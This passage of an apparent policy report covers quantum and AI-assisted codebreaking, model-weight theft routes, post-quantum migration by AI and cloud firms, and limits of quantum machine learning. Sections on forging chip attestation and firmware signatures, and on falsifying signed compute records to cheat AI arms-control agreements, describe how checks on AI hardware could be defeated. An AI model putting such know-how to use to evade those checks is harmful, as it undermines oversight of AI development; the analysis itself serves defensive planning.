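The figures are based on a constant price for computing power, so the cost would fall faster if chips got cheaper. It would fall more slowly if research slowed down, and nobody knows whether a trend measured up to 2023 will continue into the 2030s. But even at half the speed, the cost would fall to about $9 million in six years, which a government that can build a codebreaking quantum computer could afford.

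Mosca's test gives the same result. If the weights must stay secret for two years and the developer finishes migrating at the end of 2029, three years from now, the total is five years. A machine that appears at the end of 2032, six years from now, would come a year too late to expose weights that still need to be secret.

Training cost is an imperfect measure of what weights are worth. A state that cannot buy enough advanced chips at any price would value a stolen model at more than the table shows. A spy can also learn some of a developer's methods from old weights, and might study them for weaknesses that later models share. These are reasons to protect the traffic, but a six-year-old model would still be out of date.

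The argument from shelf life depends on a long gap between theft and decryption, so it doesn't apply to weights copied after the machine exists. If a developer were still using elliptic curves in 2033 and an adversary had a machine of Google's design, the adversary could break a single session key in 23 minutes and have the newest model the same day. Even IonQ's slow design, at 41 to 63 days per key on average, would be quick enough, because on the eight-month trend the cost of an equivalent model falls by only about 16% in two months. The last recordings made before the machine works would also be fairly recent, and in the table a model keeps more than a third of its value after one year's delay.

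AI could make the timing matter more. Thiergart and colleagues consider a developer close to fully automating AI research, whose models would be worth more for in-house research than for sale to customers. Such a developer's model might be out of date in weeks, but a thief who got it in time could use it to produce the next one.

### Secrets that outlast a model

User data keeps its value longest. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and legal trouble, and companies paste in contracts and source code. A conversation about a hereditary disease recorded in 2026 will still be sensitive in 2050, even if the model is no longer in use. If the conversation must stay secret for 50 years, it fails Mosca's test for any plausible arrival date of a codebreaking quantum computer.

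Some information in research messages stays sensitive much longer than the rest. A training trick discussed in 2026 will probably be common knowledge by 2032. But the same messages may contain something about an employee that a foreign intelligence service could use for blackmail years later, or describe a data centre's guards and locks, which could stay useful for longer because buildings outlast models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that stolen methods could compress years of AI progress for an adversary. That is a strong reason to guard against theft now, but a weaker reason to worry about recordings that nobody can read for six or fifteen years, because most of that progress would happen in the meantime anyway.

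For an AI developer, then, the case for hurrying post-quantum key exchange rests more on its users' secrets than on its own.

### Insiders, passwords and software flaws

A government that wants a model's weights this year has easier ways to get them than quantum codebreaking. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) draws on interviews with 32 experts to list 38 ways of stealing weights and define five security levels. Each level includes the measures of those below it.

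| Level | Attacks it should withstand | Example of an added measure |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A second proof of identity besides the password |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers and encrypted in transit |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through software that makes copying difficult |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
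| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights stored on a completely isolated network |

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Thiergart and colleagues belong to a task force that wants to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, which would mean defending against an attacker with the equivalent of a thousand experts and up to a billion dollars. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that private companies can't achieve this alone, because only a government can provide the necessary counterintelligence support and secure sites.

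Quantum codebreaking would combine two entries on RAND's list, wiretapping and breaking the encryption or authentication itself. RAND expects only a few capable states to manage an attack on core encryption schemes by any means. The other routes are open to many more people:

- **Insiders.** RAND's experts generally agreed that they are a significant source of risk. In the later RAND report on training methods, participants rated recruitment and other human routes as highly feasible for every class of attacker, amateurs included.
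- **Stolen credentials.** Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers that included teenagers, got into Microsoft, Nvidia and Samsung with deceptive messages and hijacked phone numbers.
- **Software flaws.** An unreported flaw sells for between $10,000 and $2.5 million. The supply may be growing, since Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of them by itself, as War on the Rocks reports.

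Carelessness can also expose model weights to theft. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own laptops, though less and less often. A thief who takes such a laptop gets the current model immediately, without waiting for a quantum computer.

Quantum attack ranks last today among ways to steal model weights, because no existing machine can do it. In the 2030s it would probably still rank behind insiders, stolen credentials and software flaws for nearly all attackers. It could rank near the top for the one or two states with a fast machine, if the target had not migrated to post-quantum encryption. RAND points out that a way to break an encryption scheme is expensive to obtain but cheap to use afterwards, and thinks its owner could easily use it 10,000 times a year. That would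 not apply to a slow quantum computer, which would take weeks to break each key.

This route's low rank is a poor reason to postpone migration to post-quantum encryption. A wiretap on an authorised transfer avoids the measures that catch a thief inside the network, such as SL4's limit on outgoing data, and sets off no alarm. Closing this route with ML-KEM is also much cheaper than vetting every employee. As a developer closes the easier routes, a determined state has more reason to try the remaining ones.

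### Forged updates and hardware reports

Forgery avoids the problem of shelf life because it gives access to whatever the developer has on the day of the attack. Attackers have already used forgery without quantum computers. In 2008, academics showed that a weakness in MD5, a method for computing short fingerprints of files, could let attackers create a fake certificate authority, one of the bodies that vouch for public keys. Four years later, investigators discovered that the Flame malware had been spreading with a Microsoft certificate forged by exploiting MD5. The industry had known of the problem since 2008 but had not finished replacing MD5.

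Quantum codebreaking could make a developer's most protected systems vulnerable. Under the draft SL5 standard, chips that handle model weights run only code with a valid signature. If the signatures use RSA or elliptic curves, an attacker who can break them with a quantum computer can sign malicious code, and the chips will accept it. The attacker still needs a recruited employee or a compromised supplier to get the code into the isolated network. The standard also requires tests before anyone signs code, but an attacker who forges the signature can skip them.

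Hardware attestation depends on signatures too. An AI chip can contain a private key, and the manufacturer signs a certificate for the matching public key. When the chip starts, it computes a fingerprint of its software and signs it. A server checks the signature and the certificate, and sends the key that decrypts the weights only if both are valid. The server also gives the chip a new random number to sign along with the fingerprint, so that nobody can reuse an old signature.

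An attacker who has derived the chip's private key from its public key can sign any random number and any fingerprint. The guarding server would accept the signature as proof of an approved chip running approved software, and would send the key it guards to the attacker's computer. Breaking the manufacturer's key would be even more useful to the attacker, who could then issue certificates for chips that don't exist.

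Today's attestation has more ordinary weaknesses that an intelligence agency might exploit long before it had a quantum computer. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the computer's main processor for some of the checks, according to Thiergart and colleagues. Manufacturers also do not claim that their hardware can withstand an attacker who can physically open it.

Replacing these signatures will take longer than replacing key exchange. One obstacle is the long life of some signing keys. Grover and colleagues name another, the size of the new signatures. A common elliptic-curve signature takes 64 bytes, while the smallest version of ML-DSA takes 2,420, which is awkward for a chip with little memory. SPDM, the industry standard that devices use to attest to each other, added post-quantum signatures in version 1.4, released in May 2025. According to slides from the 2025 Future of Memory and Storage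 conference, the industry was at version 1.2 and moving to 1.4 would be a "heavy lift". A developer that wants post-quantum checks in its 2030 chips has to ask the manufacturer for them years earlier.

### Checks on AI agreements

Some AI arms control proposals would use the same signatures. If two states agreed to limit the size of training runs, for example, each AI chip could keep a signed record of how long it ran and on what kind of work, and inspectors from the other side could check the records. Under related proposals, chips would report their location or would not run without a signed licence.

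A state with a codebreaking machine could cheat on such an agreement in two ways. It could break the key in each of its own chips and write false records for them, though a machine of Google's design would need more than four years to do this for 100,000 chips. Or it could break the single key the manufacturer uses to sign firmware, then install firmware that makes every chip keep false records and sign them with the chip's genuine key. The second way is far less work, and an inspector who checked the chips' signatures would find nothing wrong.

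An honest state would also have a problem, because a signature no longer proves who wrote a record once a rival might own a codebreaking machine. A state caught with an illegal training run could claim that its accuser had forged the evidence, and outsiders could not tell from the signature alone whether that was true. This would happen even if no such machine existed, as long as people thought one might.

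Post-quantum signatures would prevent both kinds of forgery, provided the chips have them from the start. Old records can be protected with the fingerprint functions in use today, which survive quantum attack about as well as AES does. If an inspector collects a fingerprint of each month's records at the end of the month, nobody can rewrite them later without the inspector noticing. Inspectors can also count chips and measure a data centre's electricity consumption without relying on signatures. A fifteen-year agreement signed in 2028 would be a bad one if it relied on elliptic-curve signatures alone.

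### What AI and cloud companies have changed

By its own account, Google has moved further than most companies that train frontier models. Google Cloud has switched the key exchange for its internal traffic to ML-KEM, and the change covers all Google services and customers' workloads on its network by default. Model weights copied between two Google data centres should therefore already be safe from the attack in the example above. The company is still migrating its public interfaces, through which outside software sends requests.

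Meta added hybrid key exchange to Fizz, its own TLS software, using Kyber, the design on which ML-KEM is based (Meta, 2024). In April 2026 it published a framework that ranks its uses of cryptography by migration level, to help other organisations do the same.

The evidence for other companies is mostly second-hand. Blanco-Romero and colleagues report that Amazon Web Services offers hybrid key exchange on the equipment that distributes incoming traffic among servers, and that Microsoft aims to complete its transition by 2033. IBM, which sells migration services together with Amazon, says that Amazon's customers can already sign with ML-DSA, while certificates for servers and users come in the final phase. OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have published comparable accounts of their systems. They rent much of their computing from the large cloud companies, which gives them some of this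 protection, but they have to migrate their own code signing and private networks themselves.

A chatbot user's message may also travel over more than one encrypted connection. The browser often connects to a content delivery company such as Cloudflare or Akamai, which decrypts the message and sends it on to the developer's servers under a different key. Schaumann, Akamai's chief information security architect, writes that the company introduced post-quantum key exchange for that second connection on 30 June 2025. It protects the message only if the developer's server also supports the method. Otherwise, an eavesdropper can record vulnerable traffic on the second connection, even if the browser's own connection is protected.

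Cloudflare advises starting to migrate encryption and authentication to post-quantum cryptography at the same time. Most published progress is in encryption, which helps users more than it protects developers' models, because the models' security depends more on signatures.

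## AI systems as codebreakers

AI companies have to defend their models against codebreaking, and those models have also begun to do some of it. They can reduce the resources a future quantum computer would need to run Shor's algorithm. They can discover new quantum attacks, including attacks on the methods meant to replace RSA and elliptic curves. They can also look for weaknesses that a government could exploit with an ordinary computer, without waiting for a quantum one. In the autumn of 2026, AI developers published examples of more efficient circuits and of a new quantum attack. In December the American and British governments confirmed a further discovery, but did not say which encryption it affects or what kind of computer it needs.

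### Cheaper circuits for Shor's algorithm

To break an elliptic-curve key, a quantum computer mostly repeats one step, adding two points on the curve, so a shorter circuit for that step shortens the whole attack. On 16 October 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos 5 had designed such a circuit in a 53-hour run with minimal human input. According to *Quantum Computing in November 2026* (2026), a Live Trading News article that also promotes a vendor's post-quantum software, the circuit has 17 times fewer gates than the smallest previous design but uses 12% more qubits.

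This does not mean that the attack takes 17 times less computation than Google estimated. "Smallest" presumably refers to the number of qubits, and designers often save qubits by using more gates. The published design with 1,100 logical qubits, for example, needs more than 100 billion Toffoli gates. With 17 times fewer gates and 12% more qubits, it would still need at least 6 billion gates and about 1,230 logical qubits, while Google's researchers had already designed an attack with 90 million gates and 1,200 qubits. Anthropic may have compared its circuit with a different design, but even a large improvement on the smallest circuit may not be an improvement on the best one.

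Researchers and AI agents are also working on point addition in ECDSA.Fail, an open project named after the elliptic-curve signature method. In September the project reported that they had cut the score on its own benchmark by 86.1%. The two results can't be multiplied, because both concern point addition and they probably start from different designs.

Circuit design suits AI agents because a program can count the gates and test the circuit on random inputs. An agent can try many variations and keep those that pass the test with fewer gates, without a person judging each one.

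Reducing the number of gates would shorten an attack more than it would shrink the machine. If AI halved the number of gates in Google's design, the gates would take 7.5 minutes instead of 15, but the machine would need nearly as many physical qubits, since most of them store the logical qubits. Slower machines would save more time. The design with 11,961 neutral atoms would break a key in 132 days instead of 264, and it would have to avoid uncorrected errors for only half as long.

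### Decoders that learn

AI can also help with error correction. The mismatches that signal an error do not show which qubit caused it, and several combinations of errors can produce the same pattern. A program called a decoder has to choose the most likely combination, and a wrong choice can corrupt the logical qubit.

Conventional decoders rely on a simplified model of how errors arise, but a neural network can learn from simulated and recorded data how errors in a particular device tend to occur together. Google DeepMind's AlphaQubit, published in 2024, made about 6% fewer mistakes than the most accurate conventional method on data from a Google processor, and about 30% fewer than a faster method. AlphaQubit was too slow to keep up with a superconducting chip, but a successor that the company described in December 2025 takes less than a microsecond per round on surface codes with a distance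 of up to 11.

A better decoder could reduce the size of a codebreaking machine. If it made patches of distance 23 as reliable as patches of distance 25 had been, each patch would take 1,057 physical qubits instead of 1,249, or 15% fewer. Decoders matter even more for the LDPC codes used in some of the smallest estimates, because those codes lack an efficient decoder, according to Google's researchers. A neural network might provide one, but researchers would still have to show that it works at the necessary size and speed. These improvements would help quantum computers for chemistry just as much as those for codebreaking.

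### The lattice papers of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers about lattices, which the ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards depend on. A lattice is a regular grid of points. Finding the grid point closest to a given spot is easy in two dimensions, but nobody knows an efficient way to do it in the hundreds of dimensions these standards use. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that an internal research version of Claude found the results. One paper describes a new way for a quantum computer to attack the two standards. The other three support the security of lattice-based encryption.

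The attack exploits a shortcut that makes the standards practical. An ML-KEM public key relies on a large table of numbers, built from blocks of 256 rows and 256 columns. Each block is determined by 256 numbers, instead of the 65,536 it would need if every entry were independent, because each row is a shifted copy of the one before it, with some signs reversed. Cryptographers call lattices with this kind of repetition structured. The repetition keeps keys short and calculations fast, but gives an attacker a pattern to work with.

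Anthropic sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November, according to *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026). Some of those cryptographers belong to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 experts from universities and industry. The panel published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (CIRG, 2026) on the same day as the papers.

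### Fast in theory and slow in practice

The panel classifies the new attack as "quasi-polynomial". Computer scientists rank algorithms by how quickly the number of steps grows as the problem gets larger. Growth is polynomial if, for example, an algorithm takes n³ steps for a problem of size n, so that doubling n multiplies the work by eight. Growth is exponential if, for example, it takes 2ⁿ steps, so that adding 1 to n doubles the work. Quasi-polynomial growth lies between the two and is much closer to polynomial. Cryptographers had believed that attacks on structured lattices took exponential time, even on a quantum computer.

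Such a ranking describes what happens when n becomes very large. It is a poor guide to which algorithm is faster at a particular n, because an algorithm whose number of steps grows slowly may need an enormous number even when n is small. The table compares two invented attacks, an old one that takes 2 to the power n/2 steps and a new one that takes 2 to the power 20 × (log₂ n)² steps.

| Size of the problem (n) | Steps in the old attack | Steps in the new attack |
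|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2¹²⁸ | 2¹²⁸⁰ |
| 1,024 | 2⁵¹² | 2²⁰⁰⁰ |
| 4,096 | 2²⁰⁴⁸ | 2²⁸⁸⁰ |
| 16,384 | 2⁸¹⁹² | 2³⁹²⁰ |

The new attack is better only in the last row, where both are hopeless. At 256 it is far worse than the old one.

Anthropic's attack has the same weakness at the sizes people use. Even under assumptions that favour the attacker, it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break ML-KEM-512 or ML-DSA-44, the smallest versions of the standards. The number 2¹⁰⁰⁰ has 302 digits. By comparison, Google's attack on an elliptic-curve key takes fewer than 2²⁷ Toffoli gates. Computer scientists call algorithms like Anthropic's "galactic" because they outperform other algorithms only on problems too large for anyone to solve.

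The new attack becomes faster relative to older ones only as the blocks get longer, but both standards fix the block length, which cryptographers call the ring degree, at 256. A user who wants more security adds blocks instead. ML-KEM-512 arranges its blocks in a two-by-two square, and ML-KEM-1024 uses a four-by-four square. Adding blocks slows the new attack, because the width of the square, called the rank, appears in the exponent of its running time.

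If NIST had strengthened the standards by lengthening the blocks, each increase would have added less protection against quantum computers than the designers expected. For now, the attack mainly affects how cryptographers should design future systems. But the fixed length of 256 does not prove that the standards are safe, because another attack based on the same idea might need much less computation at that length. CIRG expects improvements in the near future but leaves open whether they will make the standards easier to break as used in practice.

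### How far to trust the result

Martin reports that no human mathematician outside Anthropic had checked the proofs when the papers came out. The company also published them in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify each step of an argument. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes its formal statement, but not that this statement means the same as the theorem in the paper. Only AI models had compared the two, and if they missed a subtle difference, the verified proof could be of a different theorem.

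CIRG also used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate how much computation it would take. The estimate could therefore be wrong, and further work could lower it. This hardly affects the practical conclusion, because even if the attack took 2⁵⁰⁰ times less computation than the estimated 2¹⁰⁰⁰, nobody could carry it out.

Cryptographers outside the company mostly agreed. Yael Tauman Kalai of MIT said the work would not threaten today's encryption (Constantin, 2026, *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’*). The title quotes the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who was describing the work's importance to the field. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM gave the same practical assessment as Kalai in ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*. IBM developed the algorithms behind both standards, so he has a stake in their reputation,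 but he was also reporting the panel's estimate.

Anthropic is somewhat less confident in the long-term security of structured lattices, though it still considers the two standards among the strongest public-key methods available. It found no better attack for ordinary computers on any widely used lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. CIRG considers this meaningful evidence for the security of unstructured systems. The strength of such evidence depends on how thoroughly the AI searched, so the panel asks AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each.

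### Lattice attacks on ordinary computers

A footnote in the panel's assessment mentions other recent attacks on structured lattices. These attacks run on ordinary computers and use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns puzzles with many yes-or-no choices and a long list of conditions, each involving three of the choices. It holds that in the worst case, the time needed to satisfy all the conditions grows exponentially with the number of choices. Many results about the difficulty of other problems assume it is true.

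The running time of the lattice attacks based on this refutation is "slightly subexponential", so it still grows almost as fast as an exponential. Large constants may again make the attacks useless at the sizes people use. CIRG does not estimate how much computation they need or assess OpenAI's refutation. It mentions the attacks to make clear that Anthropic's result is separate. The panel still recommends ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which suggests that its members do not consider these attacks a practical threat.

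OpenAI's refutation would be a major result in computer science, so it needs careful checking. OpenAI and Anthropic announced AI-assisted proofs of several famous conjectures during 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* names the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes equations among them, and reports that nobody has verified the proofs.

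### The December warnings

On 2 December the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use, but said these posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. The same day, in a separate notice, the NSA called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat" and told operators of classified and military networks to speed up their migration. ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* presents this as a disagreement between the agencies. Steve Povolny, of the security company Exabeam, told ITPro that the two statements addressed different questions. He is probably right, because a flaw that nobody can exploit widely today can still endanger messages that a spy has recorded.

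The NSA also published guidance telling operators to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that secure websites, sign software and protect cryptocurrencies. Matishak and Martin (2026) point out in *Feds* that the guidance describes none of these methods as broken, and that none had approval for national security systems anyway. The guidance leaves the lattice-based standards unchanged.

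OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Microsoft and Oracle issued a joint statement that evening supporting faster migration. They did not name a flaw, but Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote, "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal," according to La Nación's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*. He later toned down his post.

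Britain gave the clearest official account the next day. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. He confirmed that it was separate from Anthropic's lattice papers. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. He expected the discovery to remain a national security matter and did not think criminals could exploit it.

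### What the press added

The US government has not said who made the discovery. The NSA referred to "companies" in the plural, and Whitehouse told journalists to ask the NSA. The New York Times and the Financial Times reported that before its public warning, the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that neither the agency nor the companies confirmed or denied this. The request, if it happened, suggests that the NSA took both companies' abilities seriously, but it does not establish that either of them found the flaw.

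The New York Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that a small separate team would continue the work in close coordination with the NSA, and that the agency had been testing cryptographic standards with AI for months and keeping the results secret. If this is true, the public evidence understates what the American government knows about its own encryption and everyone else's.

OpenAI may have grown worried earlier. *AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption*, published in The Standard, cites a report by The Information that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told the company's researchers to stop using its models to attack encryption because a breakthrough could "melt the internet". The order may have been a precaution, so it does not establish that the models had made such a breakthrough.

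### RSA and the rumours

A claim that AI had broken RSA spread on social media in the last week of November. Scott Aaronson wrote on 24 November that he had heard many rumours that an AI company secretly had a fast way to factor large numbers on an ordinary computer. He did not know how much to believe, and he later struck the comment out. On 28 November an app developer posted that a company had cracked 2,048-bit RSA, and Elon Musk replied that he had heard the same from a few people. Ciaran Martin, formerly of the NCSC, called the affair "a clown show" and blamed the companies' silence.

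The rumour was wrong about Anthropic's papers, which have nothing to do with RSA. News reports that RSA was unaffected mostly refer to those papers. They don't show whether the undisclosed discovery affects RSA, because neither the American agencies nor Whitehouse named the algorithms. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, found that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

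In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies*, Eamonn Postlethwaite, a cryptographer at King's College London, gave three possible explanations for the warnings. Someone may have found a better attack on RSA, Diffie–Hellman or elliptic curves for ordinary computers, which would be "fairly serious" if it was efficient. Someone may have found a better quantum attack on the same methods, which would reduce the size of the quantum computer needed. Or someone may have improved quantum error correction, which would have a similar effect. He saw no public evidence that made any one of these more likely than the others. Vladi Sassone, of the University of Southampton, understood that AI had found theoretical weaknesses with no practical use at present, and saw no need to panic.

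The NSA's guidance proposes larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet migrate. Longer keys give little protection against Shor's algorithm, so the advice makes more sense against attacks that run on ordinary computers. It also suggests that the NSA does not think RSA is completely broken. But 3,072 bits has been the agency's minimum for RSA for years, and the NSA may simply have repeated its existing rule.

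A discovery can be new, valid and relevant to encryption in use without allowing anyone to read a message. For example, the best ordinary method of factoring a 2,048-bit RSA number takes about 2¹¹² operations. A method a thousand times faster would be an important result but would still need about 2¹⁰² operations. A computer performing a billion billion operations a second would take about 160,000 years to complete them. The public statements would fit a discovery of that size or a much larger one that only a few governments could afford to use.

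### Codebreaking without a quantum computer

If AI did find an efficient attack for ordinary computers, a state strong in AI could gain much of the power that others hope to get from quantum hardware. It would not need refrigerators, lasers or a factory for quantum chips, so export controls on those would not slow it down. It could run the attack in existing data centres and would not be limited to the number of keys that one slow quantum computer can break. It could also read recorded traffic without waiting for a codebreaking quantum computer, so z in Mosca's test would fall to zero for any encryption the attack could break. A diplomatic cable recorded ten years ago under such encryption would be exposed at once.

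The United States would probably benefit first, because the leading AI companies there report their discoveries to the government, which decides which allies to tell. China also has capable AI developers and could find the same flaw independently. A rival with a similar model might need only months to catch up, so a lead based on an algorithm may be shorter than one based on hardware. Theft can also end such a lead. CBS News noted that hackers might steal these algorithms from the companies that discover them. A description of an attack may fit in a few pages, so it would be easier to move and hide than a stolen quantum computer. Philip Reiner, head of the Institute for Security and Technology, told CBS News that AI companies need to secure their models as the national security assets they have become.

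The American agencies expect criminals and foreign adversaries to obtain AI with similar abilities, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. This makes it risky for a government to keep a flaw secret so that it can read foreign messages, because its own banks and hospitals remain vulnerable to anyone whose AI finds the same flaw. The NSA has given up some of its future access to foreign traffic by urging everyone to migrate, though not its access to traffic it has already recorded.

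All this depends on an efficient attack existing. Decades of human effort have not produced one for well-chosen RSA or elliptic-curve keys, but nobody has proved that ordinary computers can't break them efficiently. Germany's cybersecurity agency told AFP it could not rule out that AI might undermine current encryption. Aaronson thinks it would be "a miracle" if all of today's cryptography survived advances in AI unharmed. His forecast covers many systems, so it could come true without RSA being broken.

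### AI and the replacement standards

CIRG advises organisations to continue migrating, because breaking RSA and elliptic curves would take a far smaller quantum computer than Anthropic's attack needs. It also advises them to choose the highest security level each application can support. The NCSC has kept its timetable, though it warns in *Cryptographic agility* (2026) that cryptography is developing faster than people are used to. Cornelißen reports that Cloudflare has brought its target forward to 2027.

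The panel also recommends combining two methods based on different mathematics, so that one discovery cannot break both. The common hybrid of ML-KEM and an elliptic-curve exchange only partly achieves this. It protects users if AI finds an attack on ML-KEM that runs on ordinary computers, but once a quantum computer can break the elliptic-curve exchange, only ML-KEM protects them.

Two post-quantum methods would close this gap. NIST has chosen HQC, a key-exchange method based on error-correcting codes instead of lattices, as a backup for ML-KEM. CIRG wants NIST and other standards bodies to approve more such alternatives, even if they are less efficient. SLH-DSA, a signature method that also avoids lattices, is already available. Its smallest signatures are 7,856 bytes, more than three times as large as ML-DSA's, so chips that already have trouble running ML-DSA would have even more trouble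 with SLH-DSA.

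## Whether quantum computers would speed up AI itself

Writers on national security often assume that a lead in quantum computing would bring a lead in AI. Federici writes that nations that combine quantum technology with AI-driven research "will compound their advantages exponentially". NSDPI's *Advancements in Quantum Computing with Policy Standards and Implications* (2026), a policy paper from the University of Virginia, predicts a "paradigm shift" for AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, is more cautious. It reports that some analysts expect quantum computers to improve machine learning, the method behind modern AI, and that this could lead to more accurate autonomous weapons.

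A lead in quantum computing would produce a lead in AI through faster computation only if three conditions were met. AI training would have to include steps that a quantum computer can complete in far fewer operations than a conventional one. The quantum computer would also have to load the training data fast enough, and be large and fast enough to outperform the chips that AI developers already use.

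### Quadratic and exponential speed-ups

With a quadratic speed-up, such as Grover's search provides, a quantum computer needs about a million steps for a task that takes an ordinary computer a trillion. With an exponential speed-up, it might need as few as 40.

To train a neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI models, a computer repeatedly runs the model on some examples, measures its errors, works out how a small change in each weight would affect them, and adjusts the weights. Nearly all of this work is multiplying large tables of numbers. *Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (Hoefler, Häner and Troyer, 2023) reports that many of the quantum methods proposed for training offer only quadratic speed-ups.

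Speed-ups larger than quadratic are rare. *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (Kammerlander, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists problems for which there is good evidence of one. It includes factoring, the simulation of molecules and a few kinds of optimisation, but not the training of neural networks. The entries closest to training concern finding a hidden pattern in noisy data. The researchers, many of whom work for Google, Microsoft or Nvidia, left out quadratic speed-ups because these are unlikely to make up for the overhead of error correction.

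A set of n qubits has 2ⁿ amplitudes, but the physicist Alexander Holevo proved in 1973 that nobody can retrieve more than n ordinary bits from it. Some of the optimism about AI comes from the number of amplitudes. Forty qubits have about a trillion, as many as a very large AI model has weights, so they might seem able to hold the whole model, although reading them would give at most 40 bits.

### Barren plateaus

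Some researchers design quantum neural networks instead of speeding up ordinary ones. A quantum neural network is a circuit with adjustable settings, which an ordinary computer changes a little at a time to reduce the circuit's errors.

To choose each change, the computer has to measure the slope, which is how much the error falls when a setting moves. In many quantum circuits the slope shrinks exponentially as the number of qubits grows, and nearly all settings look equally bad. Physicists call this a barren plateau. If the slope is one in a billion, measuring it would take about a billion billion runs, because each run gives a partly random result and the uncertainty of the average falls only with the square root of the number of runs. At 10 microseconds per run, that would take more than 300,000 years.

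Some circuits avoid the plateau, but they may not need a quantum computer. In *Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?*, Cerezo, Larocca and colleagues (2023) examined the most common ways of avoiding it and found that an ordinary computer could efficiently simulate the resulting circuits in each case, sometimes with the help of initial measurements from a quantum device. These circuits avoid the plateau by confining the calculation to a small part of the available space, which an ordinary computer can track. *Research progress on quantum neural networks and quantum machine learning* (2026) describes the same trade-off for quantum versions of the networks used to recognise images.

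This doesn't prove that quantum neural networks are useless. Cerezo and colleagues argued case by case and constructed one artificial exception. *Myths around quantum computation before full fault tolerance* (2025) stresses that a barren plateau describes the average over many settings, so a well-chosen starting point might avoid it.

A recent result also supports the case for a speed-up. In *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning*, Tomašev, McClean and Bausch (2026) describe a 2025 proof and experiment by researchers including some of their colleagues at Google. The work concerns a family of quantum models that are easy to train but whose outputs ordinary computers are believed unable to reproduce efficiently. Tomašev et al. acknowledge a substantial gap between these models and practical applications, but expect researchers to learn what such models are good for by trying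 them on larger machines, as happened with ordinary neural networks.

### Getting the data in

Hoefler and colleagues compared one Nvidia A100, an AI chip introduced in 2020, with a hypothetical quantum computer of 10,000 logical qubits. The chip can take in 10,000 gigabits of data a second, while the quantum computer could take in only one. At those rates, loading a trillion weights of 16 bits each would take the chip 1.6 seconds and the quantum computer about four and a half hours. Training changes the weights many thousands of times. Measurement also destroys a quantum state, so an algorithm may have to load the same data again for every run. Hoefler and colleagues concluded that quantum computers suit problems that need a lot of computation on little data. They did the work at Microsoft, which is developing quantum computers, so they had no obvious reason to be too pessimistic.

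Many proposed algorithms for machine learning avoid the problem by assuming a quantum memory that can supply all the data in superposition. Such a memory would need ordinary processors to control it and correct its errors, and those processors could often do the original task themselves, as Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*.

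Assumptions about data have also made some quantum algorithms look better than they were. One algorithm recommended films by storing a viewer's likely ratings as the amplitudes of a quantum state. Measuring the state selects a film, with a probability proportional to the square of its rating. In 2018 the computer scientist Ewin Tang showed that an ordinary computer could select films with nearly the same probabilities if its data were organised in a comparable way. The exponential advantage had come from how the data was stored. This is called "dequantizing" an algorithm, and researchers have since done it to several others. According to *Scalable Quantum Machine Learning* (2026), the quantum algorithm usually keeps a smaller speed-up, which is sometimes still large but no longer exponential.

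Zhao and colleagues at Google, the California Institute of Technology and other institutions offer the most promising answer to the data problem. In their method, the quantum computer receives one random example at a time, makes a small rotation that depends on the example, and then discards the example. After enough examples, the combined rotations have almost the same effect as a quantum memory containing the whole dataset. A quantum algorithm then finds the solution, and repeated measurements turn it into a compact model that an ordinary computer can use.

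Researchers have proved that for certain tasks, an ordinary computer would need exponentially more memory to match a quantum computer. The proof doesn't rest on any unproven assumption about which problems are hard. They also estimated the savings on real data, for judging whether film reviews are positive and for analysing the gene activity of cells. In these estimates, fewer than 60 logical qubits matched an ordinary computer storing 10,000 to a million times as many numbers.

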